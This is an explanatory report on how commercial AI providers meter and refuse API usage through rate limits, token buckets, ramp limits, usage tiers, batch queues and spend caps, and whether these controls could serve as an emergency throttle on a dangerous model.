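# Rate limits and usage tiers at commercial AI services as a basis for emergency throttling

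## What are rate limits, and what would emergency throttling add to them?

A rate limit is the most that a customer may use an online service in a set period, usually a minute. Companies that sell access to AI models routinely set such limits. They count requests, text, or both, and when a customer goes over the limit, the company's servers refuse further requests until some time has passed. Emergency throttling would use the same machinery to deliberately and temporarily reduce how much customers can use a model because the model, or somebody using it, has become dangerous. None of the large companies gives that as a reason for having limits. The limits might still serve that purpose, but that depends a good deal on how they work.

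### One request, there and back

Suppose an insurance company uses a program to summarise letters from its customers. Because the program has no AI model of its own, it sends each letter over the internet, with an instruction to summarise it, to a company that runs one. It does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a provider's model. A provider is any company that sells access to a model, whether or not it developed the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers that also build their own models.

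The request arrives with a key that identifies the insurer's account, and the provider's servers check what that account may still use. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes this process for two OpenAI products, the coding tool Codex and the video generator Sora. Every request passes through one check, which immediately decides how much usage to allow and whether to deduct it from the user's ordinary limit or a prepaid balance.

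If the check passes, the trained model runs and produces output. Engineers call this step inference, to distinguish it from training. An emergency throttle would reduce inference.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A 900-word letter would therefore be about 1,200 tokens of input, and a 150-word summary about 200 tokens of output. The actual output count may be much higher, because some models first produce internal reasoning that does not appear in the answer but still counts as output.

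The service then sends the summary back to the insurer. OpenAI's responses can also include the number of requests and tokens the customer has left before reaching the limit. If the insurer had already exceeded the limit, it would have received an error with the code 429 instead of a summary, often with a number of seconds to wait before trying again.

The limit applies to the insurer as a whole, not to the clerk who scanned the letter. Anthropic sets limits for each organization, according to *Rate limits*, its guide for developers. OpenAI sets limits for both organizations and the projects within them, and Google sets them for projects. The limits are also large. On the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers, an organization may send the model Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute. The insurer would reach the token limit at a little over 400 letters a minute,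 long before it reached the request limit.

The insurer may not deal with the model's developer at all. It may instead use a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that serves models on its own platform, including models that other companies developed. A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, can reach Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through two products with confusingly similar descriptions. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the inference and manages the rate limits. In the other product, Anthropic does both while AWS handles sign-in and billing, as Anthropic explains in *Claude Platform on AWS*. The two products draw on separate pools of capacity, and a customer can set up its software to move from one to the other when one fails. Slowing Claude down for AWS customers would therefore require both companies to act.

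Several other controls sit beside the plain rate limit:

- A usage tier is a class of customers who share the same standard limits. Providers assign tiers mostly by spending and account history.
- A token bucket is a way of metering, in which an allowance of credits refills steadily and each request draws it down.
- A ramp limit caps how fast a customer's use may grow, so it can stop a customer who is still well under the rate limit.
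- A spend cap is the most a customer may spend in a period before access pauses.
- Reserved capacity is throughput that a customer has paid for in advance and that the provider has promised to supply.
- A weekly cap limits how much a subscriber may use a product in a week. It applies to people who pay a flat fee for a chatbot or a coding tool, and not to the insurer, which pays by the token.

### What the companies say the limits are for

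Providers give largely the same reasons for rate limits. OpenAI lists protection against abuse, fair access, and control of the total load on its servers. Google lists fair usage, protection against abuse, and system performance. Anthropic says it wants to mitigate misuse and manage capacity, and that limits also reduce unintentional overspending and share resources fairly among users.

Limited capacity shapes most of the other reasons for rate limits. A provider has only so many chips, and one customer's runaway program can slow the service for everyone else. When users kept running into the limits on Codex and Sora, Cohen explained that if OpenAI had just raised them, it would have lost its means of smoothing demand and sharing access fairly, and would have run out of capacity to serve everyone.

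Protection from overspending is for the customer's benefit as much as the provider's. A faulty program can send requests in a loop all night, and each one costs money. Google therefore has limits on spending as well as on requests. In July 2026 they could hold a customer on its first paid tier to $10 in any ten minutes. The idea is older than the sale of AI models. AWS, in *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints*, its general guidance for cloud customers, gives two purposes for quotas, and one of them is to stop people from accidentally setting up more resources than they need. (The other, again, is abuse.)

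In the context of rate limits, "abuse" mostly means misuse that harms the service itself. OpenAI's example is a malicious actor who floods the API with requests in order to overload it. In the emergencies that would call for throttling, the service would be working normally, and the harm would fall on people outside it, such as the targets of a fraud campaign or of automated break-ins carried out by a model. Ordinary rate limits still offer some protection against these harms, because a cap on volume holds back somebody who needs volume to do harm. Anthropic starts some new organizations on limits below its standard ones, partly to prevent fraud. OpenAI advises companies that build products on its models to limit each of their own users by the day, week or month, as a protection against "automated and high-volume misuse". AI governance researchers have begun to take an interest in the systems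 that track usage. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, includes the usage and token accounting that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already do for each request.

One sentence in Anthropic's guide matters more for emergencies than it was probably meant to. The limits, Anthropic writes, represent "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums". Google likewise warns that its limits "are not guaranteed" and that actual capacity may vary. A provider that supplied an ordinary customer with less than the published limit would therefore not be breaking a promise contained in the limit itself. (A customer with reserved capacity does have a promise, and individual contracts may add others.)

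The same sentence also points to a weakness, because a maximum does not show how much the customer uses. If the insurer receives 30 letters a minute, it uses less than a tenth of the 500,000 input tokens it may send, so the provider could cut that limit by 90 per cent without reducing the insurer's use.

### Throttling, suspension and shutdown

People use these words loosely, and "switching the AI off" can mean any of them. Throttling a service means slowing it. If the provider cut the insurer's limit to 25,000 input tokens a minute, the program could summarize about 20 letters a minute. With 30 arriving each minute, a backlog would grow, but every letter would eventually get its summary if the slow period did not last too long.

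Suspending a service means withdrawing it temporarily. Spend caps already do this to individual customers. An organization on Anthropic's lowest standard tier that has spent $500 in a calendar month loses access until the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. An emergency suspension would cut off every customer of a model while engineers looked for the fault.

Shutting a system down means stopping it altogether. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that produced toxic messages, after just 16 hours. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what developers can do when a released model proves dangerous, cites Tay as a precedent, though an unusually easy one, because hardly anyone had come to depend on it in that time.

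### Why anyone would want a partial measure

One reason to slow a model down rather than shut it off is that, in the early hours of an incident, nobody may know whether the model is dangerous. The evidence may be a few odd logs and a journalist's report, with an innocent explanation that fits both.

A milder measure can be justified on weaker evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and *L* the loss that the measure causes either way. The measure is worth taking when *p* is greater than *L/H*. In an invented example, a shutdown would prevent 1,000 units of harm and cause a loss of 100, so it is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 10 per cent. A throttle would prevent 500 units of harm and cause a loss of 10, so it is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 2 per cent. Throttling is the best of the three options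 when *p* is between 2 and 18 per cent. Above 18 per cent, shutdown is best because the extra harm it would prevent, weighted by *p*, outweighs the extra loss.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that throttling prevents half the harm. If it prevented only a twentieth, the threshold would be 10/50, or 20 per cent, and the mild measure would need stronger evidence than the drastic one. How much harm throttling prevents depends on the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest limits on frequency for harms that grow with volume, such as the mass production of misinformation. For dangerous biological designs, they suggest filtering the model's outputs instead. An attacker may need only one good answer, which a slow service will still deliver.

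The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, draws a similar line about evidence. It contemplates graded measures, from throttling to shutdown, on "evidence of a credible risk", but an emergency order would require a finding that an incident had already occurred.

Shutting down a model would also harm people who depend on it and have done nothing wrong. Ordinary failures give some idea of the effects. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents, notes that an incident at this scale can disrupt thousands of customer requests, leading to lost revenue and higher support costs. A deliberate shutdown would hit every customer at once. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could break applications built on the model and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They expect the problem to get worse as more users adopt models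 for more sensitive work, which would make companies more reluctant to act. A throttle can spare some of these people. In one of their scenarios, a company allows customers fewer prompts per hour but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy firms.

Exemptions can fail, though. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but withdraws the model from everyone, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

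A throttle is also easy to undo. The provider raises the limit again, and the insurer's program carries on with the same account, key and code. Deleting a model is among the hardest measures to reverse. Being able to undo a measure matters most when the alarm turns out to be false. On the arithmetic above, a sensible company should expect that to happen often, because a measure worth taking at a probability of 2 per cent will usually have been unnecessary. But raising the limit may not undo the effects on customers. Some will have missed deadlines, and some may have moved to a competitor and stayed there.

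### From billing control to emergency brake

So the case for having some partial measure is fairly good, at least for dangers that grow with volume. It is much less obvious that the existing limits, which were built for capacity and billing, would work as one in an emergency.

A rate limit on an API account governs only the requests that pass through that account. It does not by itself limit use of the same model on a cloud host's platform, or the provider's own use of its models. It also does not affect a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues leave such openly available models out of their scheme because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

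AI services routinely refuse requests from customers over their limits, and each refusal takes only a moment. Lowering every customer's limits at once, on every platform, is a different operation that also includes the time people need to notice the danger and decide what to do.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because it depends on how close customers are to their limits, as the insurer with its 30 letters a minute illustrates. Cutting limits by 90 per cent could cut inference by nearly 90 per cent if most usage came from customers near their limits, or by almost nothing if most customers had plenty of room to spare.

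Emergency throttling also requires someone with the authority to impose it. A provider can change its own standard limits but not a competitor's, and if it slows its service alone, its customers, including the dangerous ones, may move to another provider. An industry-wide slowdown would need either an agreement among competing companies or an order from a government with the legal power to issue one.

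## How does a provider count usage and refuse a request?

A provider keeps a running count of each customer's usage and checks it whenever a request arrives. One common method is the token bucket, which comes from computer networking and which Anthropic uses for its API. Engineers call the method's units tokens, but "credits" is less confusing here because the tokens in an AI model's limits are pieces of text.

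### The token bucket

A bucket holds at most *B* credits and refills at a steady rate of *r* credits a second. Once it is full, further credits spill over and do not count. Each request has a cost. If the level covers the cost, the request passes and its cost comes out of the bucket. Otherwise the provider refuses the request. After *t* seconds without any requests, the level is:

min(*B*, level + *r* · *t*)

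*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, gives an example in which a bucket holds 4 credits and gains a third of a credit every millisecond. One packet of data arrives each millisecond and uses 1 credit.

| Arrival time (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level just before | 4 | 3⅓ | 2⅔ | 2 | 1⅓ | ⅔ |
| Level just after | 3 | 2⅓ | 1⅔ | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ (refused) |

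The sender was sending packets three times as fast as the bucket refilled, and five still got through. The bucket's capacity allows short bursts like this one, while the refill rate limits the average over a longer period.

A customer can spend at most *B* + *r* · *T* credits in any period of length *T*, because the bucket holds at most *B* credits at the start and gains at most *r* · *T* during the period. *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, applies the same bound to the data that a sender may put onto a network with a promised quality of service.

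As of December 2026, Anthropic limits customers in its highest standard tier to 800,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2. At one credit per output token, credits refill at about 13,333 a second. Assuming each answer streams at 80 tokens a second, a customer can keep about 166 answers going at once. A 90 per cent cut would reduce the refill rate to about 1,333 credits a second, enough for 16 simultaneous answers.

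Those are steady rates, and bursts could be larger. Anthropic does not publish the bucket's capacity. If it were a full minute's allowance, or 800,000 credits, and the provider cut only the refill rate by 90 per cent, a customer with a full bucket could still use 880,000 tokens in the first minute, which is more than its old steady rate. To bring that down to 160,000, the provider would also need to cut the capacity by 90 per cent and remove any stored credits above the new capacity. This would matter little if the bucket held only a second's worth of credits. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which suggests a small bucket, at least for requests.

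According to the textbook chapter, a token bucket does not transfer one sender's unused allowance to other senders. This suits an emergency, because a provider can cut one customer's limit without automatically raising anyone else's.

### Fixed and rolling windows

A provider can also count usage within a window of time. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, adds the estimated tokens of each request to a running total and resets the total every minute. This method is called a fixed window. Its well-known weakness is that a customer with a limit of 800,000 tokens a minute could use them all just before a reset and another 800,000 just after it.

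A rolling window closes the gap by always counting usage over the last 60 seconds. But the server has to store the time of each piece of usage, whereas a token bucket needs only the level and the time of the last update. AWS's *Optimize your applications for scale and reliability on Amazon Bedrock* includes a sample rolling counter for customers who want to stay below their limits. The counter stores a list of times and token counts and deletes entries more than 60 seconds old.

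Google uses both kinds. Its daily request quotas reset at midnight Pacific time, while its spending limits cover a rolling ten minutes. A daily quota would be awkward to use in an emergency. If Google halved one at noon, a customer that had used 60 per cent of the old quota would have to stop until midnight, while one that had used nothing could continue at full speed until it reached the new limit. Both could start again at midnight.

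Providers that set per-minute limits usually enforce limits over shorter periods too. Microsoft checks the rate of requests over periods of 1 or 10 seconds, so a customer allowed 600 requests a minute may be refused after sending more than 10 in one second. In effect, a small bucket limits the peak rate and a larger one limits the average, and each request has to satisfy both.

### What the provider counts

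Providers disagree about what uses up a limit. The differences look technical, but they affect how much inference a given cut would remove.

| Service | Standard short-term limits | How output counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens, each separately | As the model produces it |
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens | Through the declared maximum |
| Google | Requests and input tokens | Only through limits on spending |
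| Microsoft | Requests and tokens | Through the declared maximum, added to the input |
| AWS (main Bedrock endpoint) | Input and output tokens together, and requests for some models | Declared maximum first, actual output later |

The declared maximum is a number that the customer's software sends with a request, usually as "max_tokens", to cap the length of the answer. Because a provider cannot know in advance how long an answer will be, OpenAI counts the larger of the declared maximum and the estimated size of the request against the limit. The insurer's 1,200-token letter would therefore count as 1,200 tokens if the program allowed 200 tokens for the summary, and as 4,000 if it allowed 4,000, even if the summary were the same length both times. Anthropic ignores the declared maximum for rate limits and counts output as the model generates it.

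Amazon Bedrock counts a request's tokens against the customer's quota in stages, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. When the request arrives, AWS deducts the input tokens plus the declared maximum output. It adjusts the deduction while the model is writing and returns any unused quota at the end. In AWS's example, a request has 4,000 countable input tokens and a declared maximum output of 32,000, so AWS initially deducts 36,000 tokens. The answer is 1,000 tokens long, and the final deduction is 9,000.

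Reserving quota in this way can make a cut much harsher or much milder than it looks. In an AWS example, a customer has a quota of 2 million tokens a minute and sends requests of 500 tokens. If the customer's software sets no maximum answer length, Bedrock reserves quota for the longest answer the model can give, in this case 64,000 tokens, and the quota has room for only 31 requests at once. A 90 per cent cut would leave room for 3. But if the customer then set a maximum of 1,000 tokens, the reduced quota would have room for 133 requests, more than four times as many as before the cut.

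The final deduction of 9,000 in AWS's example includes another adjustment, the burndown rate. This is the number of quota tokens that each output token uses up. Output is the slower part of inference, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and AWS weights it accordingly for some models:

- The rate is 15 for version 4.8 of Anthropic's Claude models.
- It is 10 for several newer Claude models, among them Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.
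- It is 5 for Claude models up to version 4.7.
- For most other models it is 1.

The insurer's letter and its 200-token summary would use 1,400 tokens of quota at a burndown rate of 1, and 4,200 at a rate of 15. The customer's bill would be the same, because AWS charges for actual tokens. In principle, AWS could therefore slow its customers by raising a burndown rate without changing their quotas. This would most affect customers whose software generates a lot of text.

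The first deduction does not include the burndown rate, though. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and a declared maximum of 1,000 reserves 2,000 tokens. If the model writes the full 1,000 at a burndown rate of 15, the final deduction is 16,000. A customer could start many more requests in a short burst than its quota covers. AWS corrects the count as the model generates its answers, but by then some of the inference has happened.

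Not all input counts. Customers often send the same long instructions with every request, and the provider can store, or cache, the processed version. Anthropic and AWS both leave input read from a cache out of the limit. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80 per cent of its input in the cache can process 10 million. (Google's guide and OpenAI's do not list such an exclusion.)

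A provider also has to decide which models share a count. Anthropic counts Fable 5.2 separately from Fable 5 and 5.1, which share one limit. If it cut only the Fable 5.2 limit, a customer could send the refused requests to an older Fable model. Amazon Bedrock has a similar division between two endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes combined quotas for input and output on one endpoint and separate quotas on the other. The burndown rates apply only to the endpoint with combined quotas. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* explains that AWS tracks traffic to the two endpoints independently. If AWS cut the quotas on only one, customers could send their requests to the other.

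### Limits on growth

Ramp limits, the caps on how fast usage may grow, depend on what the customer has been doing lately.

Anthropic sets a customer's ramp limit for a model by adding a fixed step to the customer's highest usage in any recent minute. If usage rises above that peak, the ramp limit rises too, until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. After a quieter period it falls again, but never below a starting amount. Anthropic counts input and output separately when applying the ramp limit. The step and the starting amount vary by model and can change. The error message for exceeding the limit usually includes the current step.

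The insurer's 30 letters a minute use 36,000 input tokens. With an invented step of 20,000 tokens, its ramp limit would be 56,000 (assuming the starting amount is lower). If its usage grew as fast as possible, it would take 24 minutes to reach its full limit of 500,000.

As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers whose traffic has reached a million input tokens a minute to increase it by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic takes about an hour and a half to grow from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute. The exact point at which OpenAI starts to refuse requests varies with the model and traffic.

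In an emergency, ramp limits could restrain customers like the insurer, which leaves most of its rate limit unused. Setting its ramp step to zero would keep its usage close to its recent peak. The same measure would hold back an attacker about to expand from a small trial to a large campaign. But an attacker with hundreds of accounts could still use the starting amount on each one.

Ramp limits would also affect recovery. If an emergency cut keeps a customer's usage low for hours, the customer's recent peak falls too. When the provider restores the old rate limit, the ramp limit may still stop the customer from going straight back to its old volume. This helps the provider by spreading out the return of demand, but the customer waits longer than the announcement would suggest.

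Microsoft goes further than limiting growth. Its pay-as-you-go customers share a pool of capacity, and when demand approaches that capacity, the system automatically lowers the effective limit of individual deployments, which are the separate copies of a model's settings that customers create. The configured quota stays the same, and customers can detect the cut only by reading the lower limit in the response. The cut typically ends within a few hours. This is about as near as ordinary operations come to emergency throttling. Microsoft evidently can override a customer's published limit without negotiating first, although it does this in response to high demand rather than danger.

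### Batch jobs wait in a separate queue

Customers who do not need an immediate answer can submit a batch, a large set of requests that the provider processes when it has spare capacity. AWS, for instance, allows 24 hours for a batch and charges half the usual price.

Providers limit batch jobs by how much work is waiting as well as by how fast requests arrive. Anthropic allows an organization in its highest standard tier up to 500,000 queued batch requests across all models, and it exempts batches from its ramp limits. OpenAI limits the input tokens queued for each model, and a job's tokens stop counting toward the limit when the job finishes. Google also counts queued tokens by model, and it lets a project run up to 100 batch jobs at a time.

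Lowering the ordinary limits would therefore not affect the batch queue. Lowering the queue limit would stop new submissions but not the requests already waiting, which may number 500,000 for a single customer. To reduce that inference, the provider would have to slow or pause batch processing. This is probably the easiest cut to make technically, because the provider already decides when batch work runs and customers have agreed to wait. But it is not a rate limit, so a plan for emergency throttling has to include it separately.

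### One count on many servers

A large service runs on many servers, and two requests from the same customer may reach different ones. If ten servers each kept a full-size bucket for the insurer, the insurer could use ten times its limit. If each kept a bucket a tenth of the size, the insurer would reach its limit early whenever its requests went to the same server. A single shared count avoids both problems, but every request has to wait while the server checks the count.

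In OpenAI's description of its system for Codex and Sora, Cohen explains that the system deducts usage from the rate limit while the request waits, but from a prepaid balance slightly later. If the delay lets a user overspend, OpenAI refunds the difference. *Inside OpenAI's Real-Time Access Engine* (Nelissen, 2026), an interview with Cohen published by the software vendor Stigg, adds that OpenAI keeps the balances in a database divided among many machines and uses several layers of checks to make sure that no customer pays twice for the same usage.

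The provider deliberately counts usage less carefully for rate limits. A server checks its own memory for duplicate requests, but the system does not try to catch every duplicate. Cohen points out that a correction often comes too late to be useful. If engineers discover a day later that they counted a request twice against a five-hour window, that window has already closed. According to Nelissen, the looser counting has caused no material problems.

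This kind of error, a few per cent either way, hardly matters in an emergency cut of 90 per cent. Microsoft likewise warns that enforcement across its servers may not be perfectly precise. How soon a new limit would reach every server matters more, and is unknown.

Providers publish little about most of the systems they use to count usage and refuse requests. Anthropic's guide says it uses a token bucket but does not explain how its servers share one. Google's guide lists limits without describing how Google enforces them. AWS's customer documentation explains in detail how deductions are calculated, but does not cover the system that performs them. OpenAI's account is the fullest, but it covers two products for individual users and may not apply to the API that businesses use.

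### What a refusal looks like

The error code for a customer over its limit, 429, formally means "too many requests", but providers also use it for other problems. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists an empty prepaid balance and an exhausted spending limit among the causes. A shortage of capacity at the provider's end often has a different code. OpenAI uses 503 when a model is overloaded, and AWS uses 503 for temporary trouble with the service. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives 529 for a capacity shortage. But Google's *Rate limits and quotas* gives 429 both for a customer over its quota and for a model that has run out of capacity.

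None of these codes means a deliberate slowdown for safety reasons. Microsoft reports that many customers already mistake a capacity shortage for a problem with their own quota and apply for a larger one. If a provider signalled an emergency cut with an ordinary 429, many customers would probably ask for higher limits. A new error message could avoid some of the confusion, but older software would not recognise it.

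A provider may tell a refused program how many seconds to wait, using a line of data called the retry-after header. OpenAI advises customers to treat this number as a minimum and add a small random delay, so that programs refused at the same moment do not all retry together. The random delay would matter more than usual if a provider cut off thousands of customers at once. A provider could also throttle customers by lengthening the wait in the header, but OpenAI's software libraries differ by version in how they treat long waits, and some may give up and report the error.

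Without a header, software usually uses exponential backoff, in which it waits a little after the first failure and roughly doubles the wait after each further one. Anthropic's libraries do this automatically and retry twice by default. AWS publishes sample code that waits 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, plus a small random extra, and then gives up. Customers might never notice a throttle of a few seconds, but after about 15 seconds a program built on that sample would start to report failures. AWS recommends spreading retries over a full minute when a customer has reached a per-minute limit, which its sample does not do. The insurer would eventually get all its summaries only if its program saved the refused letters and sent them again later.

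Retries also add traffic when the provider is trying to reduce it. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests a minute and an emergency cut leaves room for 100. If the software retries each of the 900 refused requests twice without success, the provider's servers have to answer 2,800 requests. Traffic can grow much more when a program adds its own retries on top of a library's built-in ones, a practice Microsoft warns about. With six attempts in the outer layer and three in the inner one, a single request can turn into 18.

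Refusing those requests takes the provider little computation, because the model never runs. In the textbook bucket a refused packet uses no credits, but OpenAI and Microsoft count unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit. A program that keeps resending may use up its reduced allowance on refusals, so a 90 per cent cut in the limit could remove more than 90 per cent of its useful work.

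### Answers that have already started

A rate limit mostly acts when a request arrives. Other answers may already be in progress by then, streaming to customers as the model writes them. At the assumed 80 tokens a second, the insurer's summaries would finish in 2 or 3 seconds. A sample program in Anthropic's *Streaming messages* allows an answer of up to 128,000 tokens, which would take nearly 27 minutes. If a provider cut its limits but let running answers finish, some customers could keep receiving output for that long.

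Providers can stop an answer partway. The server has already reported success by the time it starts sending text, so it sends the error inside the stream. Anthropic does this occasionally when its service is overloaded, and OpenAI also tells customers in its guide to expect errors after a stream has begun. Neither company specifies in its guides whether it stops answers in progress when a customer's limit falls. Anthropic would at least have the figures to do so, because it measures output against the limit in real time.

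Cutting answers short creates extra work. Anthropic advises customers to save the text they have received and ask the model to continue from there. This takes a new request, which has to pass the reduced limit, and the model has to read the partial answer as input. Customers can't save an unfinished block of reasoning or an unfinished instruction to another program, so the model has to produce it again.

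## How do usage tiers set each customer's limits?

The size of a customer's bucket depends mostly on its usage tier. The table below gives the tiers that Anthropic listed on 1 December 2026 and OpenAI listed on 24 November. Google's tiers come from the 22 October version of its developer guide, *Billing*, and its ten-minute spending limits are those it listed on 2 October.

| Provider and date | Tier | How a customer gets in | Most it may spend |
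|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1 December 2026 | Evaluation | New, or has little usage history | Not published |
| | Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 a month |
| | Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 a month |
| | Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 a month |
| | Custom | Arrangement with Anthropic | No monthly cap |
| OpenAI, 24 November 2026 | Free | Lives in a supported country | $100 a month |
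| | Build | $5 in total credit purchases | $500 a month |
| | Launch | $100 in total credit purchases | $5,000 a month |
| | Grow | $500 in total credit purchases | $200,000 a month |
| Google, October 2026 | Free | Active project or free trial | No cap listed |
| | Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 a month; $10 in ten minutes |
| | Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 a month; $50 in ten minutes |
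| | Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more a month; $200 in ten minutes |

### How far apart the tiers are

Anthropic publishes rate limits for three of its five tiers. For Claude Fable 5.2 they are:

| Tier | Requests a minute | Input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
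| Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Scale divided by Start | 3.25 | 8 | 8 |

The full range is wider than eight to one, because Evaluation customers get less than the Start limits and Custom customers negotiate theirs. The ratio also depends on the model, and is five to one for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's tiers are much further apart. It allows 1 million tokens a minute on Build and 40 million on Grow for its Astra, Sol and Terra models, and from 2 million to 180 million for Luna.

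Given these gaps, a provider could throttle usage crudely by moving everyone down to the lowest paid tier. Its servers already enforce that tier's limits, so nobody would have to work out new ones during an emergency. On Fable 5.2, moving everyone to Start would cut the token limits of Scale customers by 87.5 per cent and those of Build customers by two-thirds, while Start customers' limits would not change. At OpenAI, moving everyone to Build would cut the limits of Grow customers on Astra by 97.5 per cent.

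But a tier also carries a monthly spend cap. A Scale customer moved to Start after spending $30,000 that month would already be over Start's $500 cap. Unless Anthropic lowered the rate limits without lowering the spend cap, the move would cut off its largest customers instead of slowing them down.

### How customers move up

Most upgrades need no human decision. OpenAI upgrades an organization as soon as its total credit purchases reach the threshold. It lists no waiting period, so an organization can reach the top tier just by buying $500 of credits. Google makes customers wait, but once they qualify for Tier 2 or 3, the upgrade takes effect within ten minutes. In rare cases, Google turns down a request because of "other factors identified during the review process". Anthropic also upgrades organizations automatically, but it publishes no thresholds. Anthropic customers who want to move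 up sooner can request a higher tier from their account page or contact support.

Google automated its tier upgrades in March 2026 and lowered the spending they require, as Stephen and Babar announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (2026). The automation has sometimes failed. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer who had spent nearly $2,000 describes being stuck on Tier 1, whose $250 cap had cut off an application with real users until the next month. Buying more credit made no difference. In another post, *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, a developer reports that Google's billing page showed Tier 2 while its rate-limit page showed Tier 1. These are two customers' own reports and can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that Google keeps a customer's tier in more than one system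 and that a change in one may not reach the other. An emergency cut made by changing tiers could fail in the same way.

Even when automatic upgrades work, they would let customers undo a cut by buying credits. Suppose OpenAI reduced every tier's limits by 90 per cent. A Launch customer would drop from 4 million tokens a minute on Astra to 400,000. It could then reach Grow by buying at most $400 more in credits, and the reduced limit there would be 4 million, the same as it had before. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to freeze upgrades when it cut the limits.

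### Whether a provider may lower the limits

Google has the clearest right to lower customers' limits. Under the 2021 version of its general API terms, Google sets and enforces limits "in our sole discretion", and customers agree not to get around them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) require customers to accept those general terms. In late July 2026, Google gave Tier 2 customers a ten-minute spending limit of $200, and by October it had cut the limit to $50.

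Anthropic's usage policy, in the version effective from 12 November 2026, allows it to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. That version added the word "limit". But the clause is about enforcing the policy, so it reads most naturally as a power over customers who break the rules, not over all customers at once. Anthropic has wider freedom to restrict use because its published limits are maximums, not promises. It evidently expects to change them, since its developer guide, *Rate Limits API*, advises customers to look up their limits regularly because stored values "drift when Anthropic adjusts them".

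Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, as ConductAtlas quotes them, also exclude liability for any losses a customer suffers from a suspension of service, including lost data and profits. A customer could argue that this exclusion does not apply to a slowdown, because a slowdown is not a suspension.

An OpenAI clause quoted by ConductAtlas is closer to an emergency rule. It allows OpenAI to suspend or terminate access when it decides this is necessary to prevent harm to the customer, to others or to OpenAI. The clause doesn't mention slowing access, but a company that can cut a customer off to prevent harm can presumably slow it down too. Overall, customers on standard tiers seem to have little contractual protection against cuts to their limits.

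### Whose limit it is

An emergency cut to rate limits has to apply to the right unit, which may be a whole organization or one part of it. At Anthropic, a customer organization can set lower limits for its workspaces, which are separate areas for different teams or products, and OpenAI's customers can do the same for their projects.

At Google, the billing account determines the tier and the monthly cap, and every project on the account inherits both. Google counts requests and tokens separately for each project, however, which implies that a customer with ten projects has ten sets of rate limits and one monthly cap. If so, the customer could soften a cut in the rate limits by spreading its requests over more projects, so an emergency cut would probably have to apply to the billing account. Even then, customers can move a project to another billing account, where it takes on that account's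 tier.

Customers can read their limits, and lower some of them, from their own software. Through Anthropic's interface, an organization can set a workspace's limit for a group of models to any lower figure, including zero, but it cannot change its organization-wide limits. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* describes how to lower a project's limits with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud settings as code.

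These interfaces could help in an emergency because the customer knows which of its work can wait, and Anthropic could not easily judge that from outside. The insurer might have one workspace for claims letters and another for marketing copy. If Anthropic asked it to halve its usage, it could set the marketing workspace's limit to zero and leave the claims workspace unchanged.

The interfaces have some awkward properties for this purpose, though:

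- A change to an Anthropic workspace takes effect within about an hour, and the old limit applies until then. (That figure covers changes by customers, not changes that Anthropic makes to an organization's limits.)
- When a customer changes several of a workspace's limits at once, Anthropic applies them one at a time. If the second change fails, the first stays in force.
- Customers cannot lower the number of batch requests that a workspace may have waiting.
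- Deleting a limit from a Terraform file does not reset it at OpenAI. An engineer who imposed a temporary cut and then deleted the line to end it would leave the cut in place.

Each group of models has the same permanent identifier in every Anthropic organization, so an instruction to throttle one group for all customers would at least be easy to write.

### Spend caps as a second control

A rate limit restricts how fast a customer can use a service, while a monthly spend cap restricts the customer's total spending. For small customers, the cap is much tighter. Google's Tier 1 limits customers to $10 every ten minutes and $250 a month, so a customer spending at the full rate would reach the cap in a little over four hours. Over a 30-day month, the ten-minute limit alone would allow $43,200. If Google cut that limit by 90 per cent, it would still allow $4,320 a month, about 17 times the cap,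 so a customer that spread its work evenly would not notice the cut.

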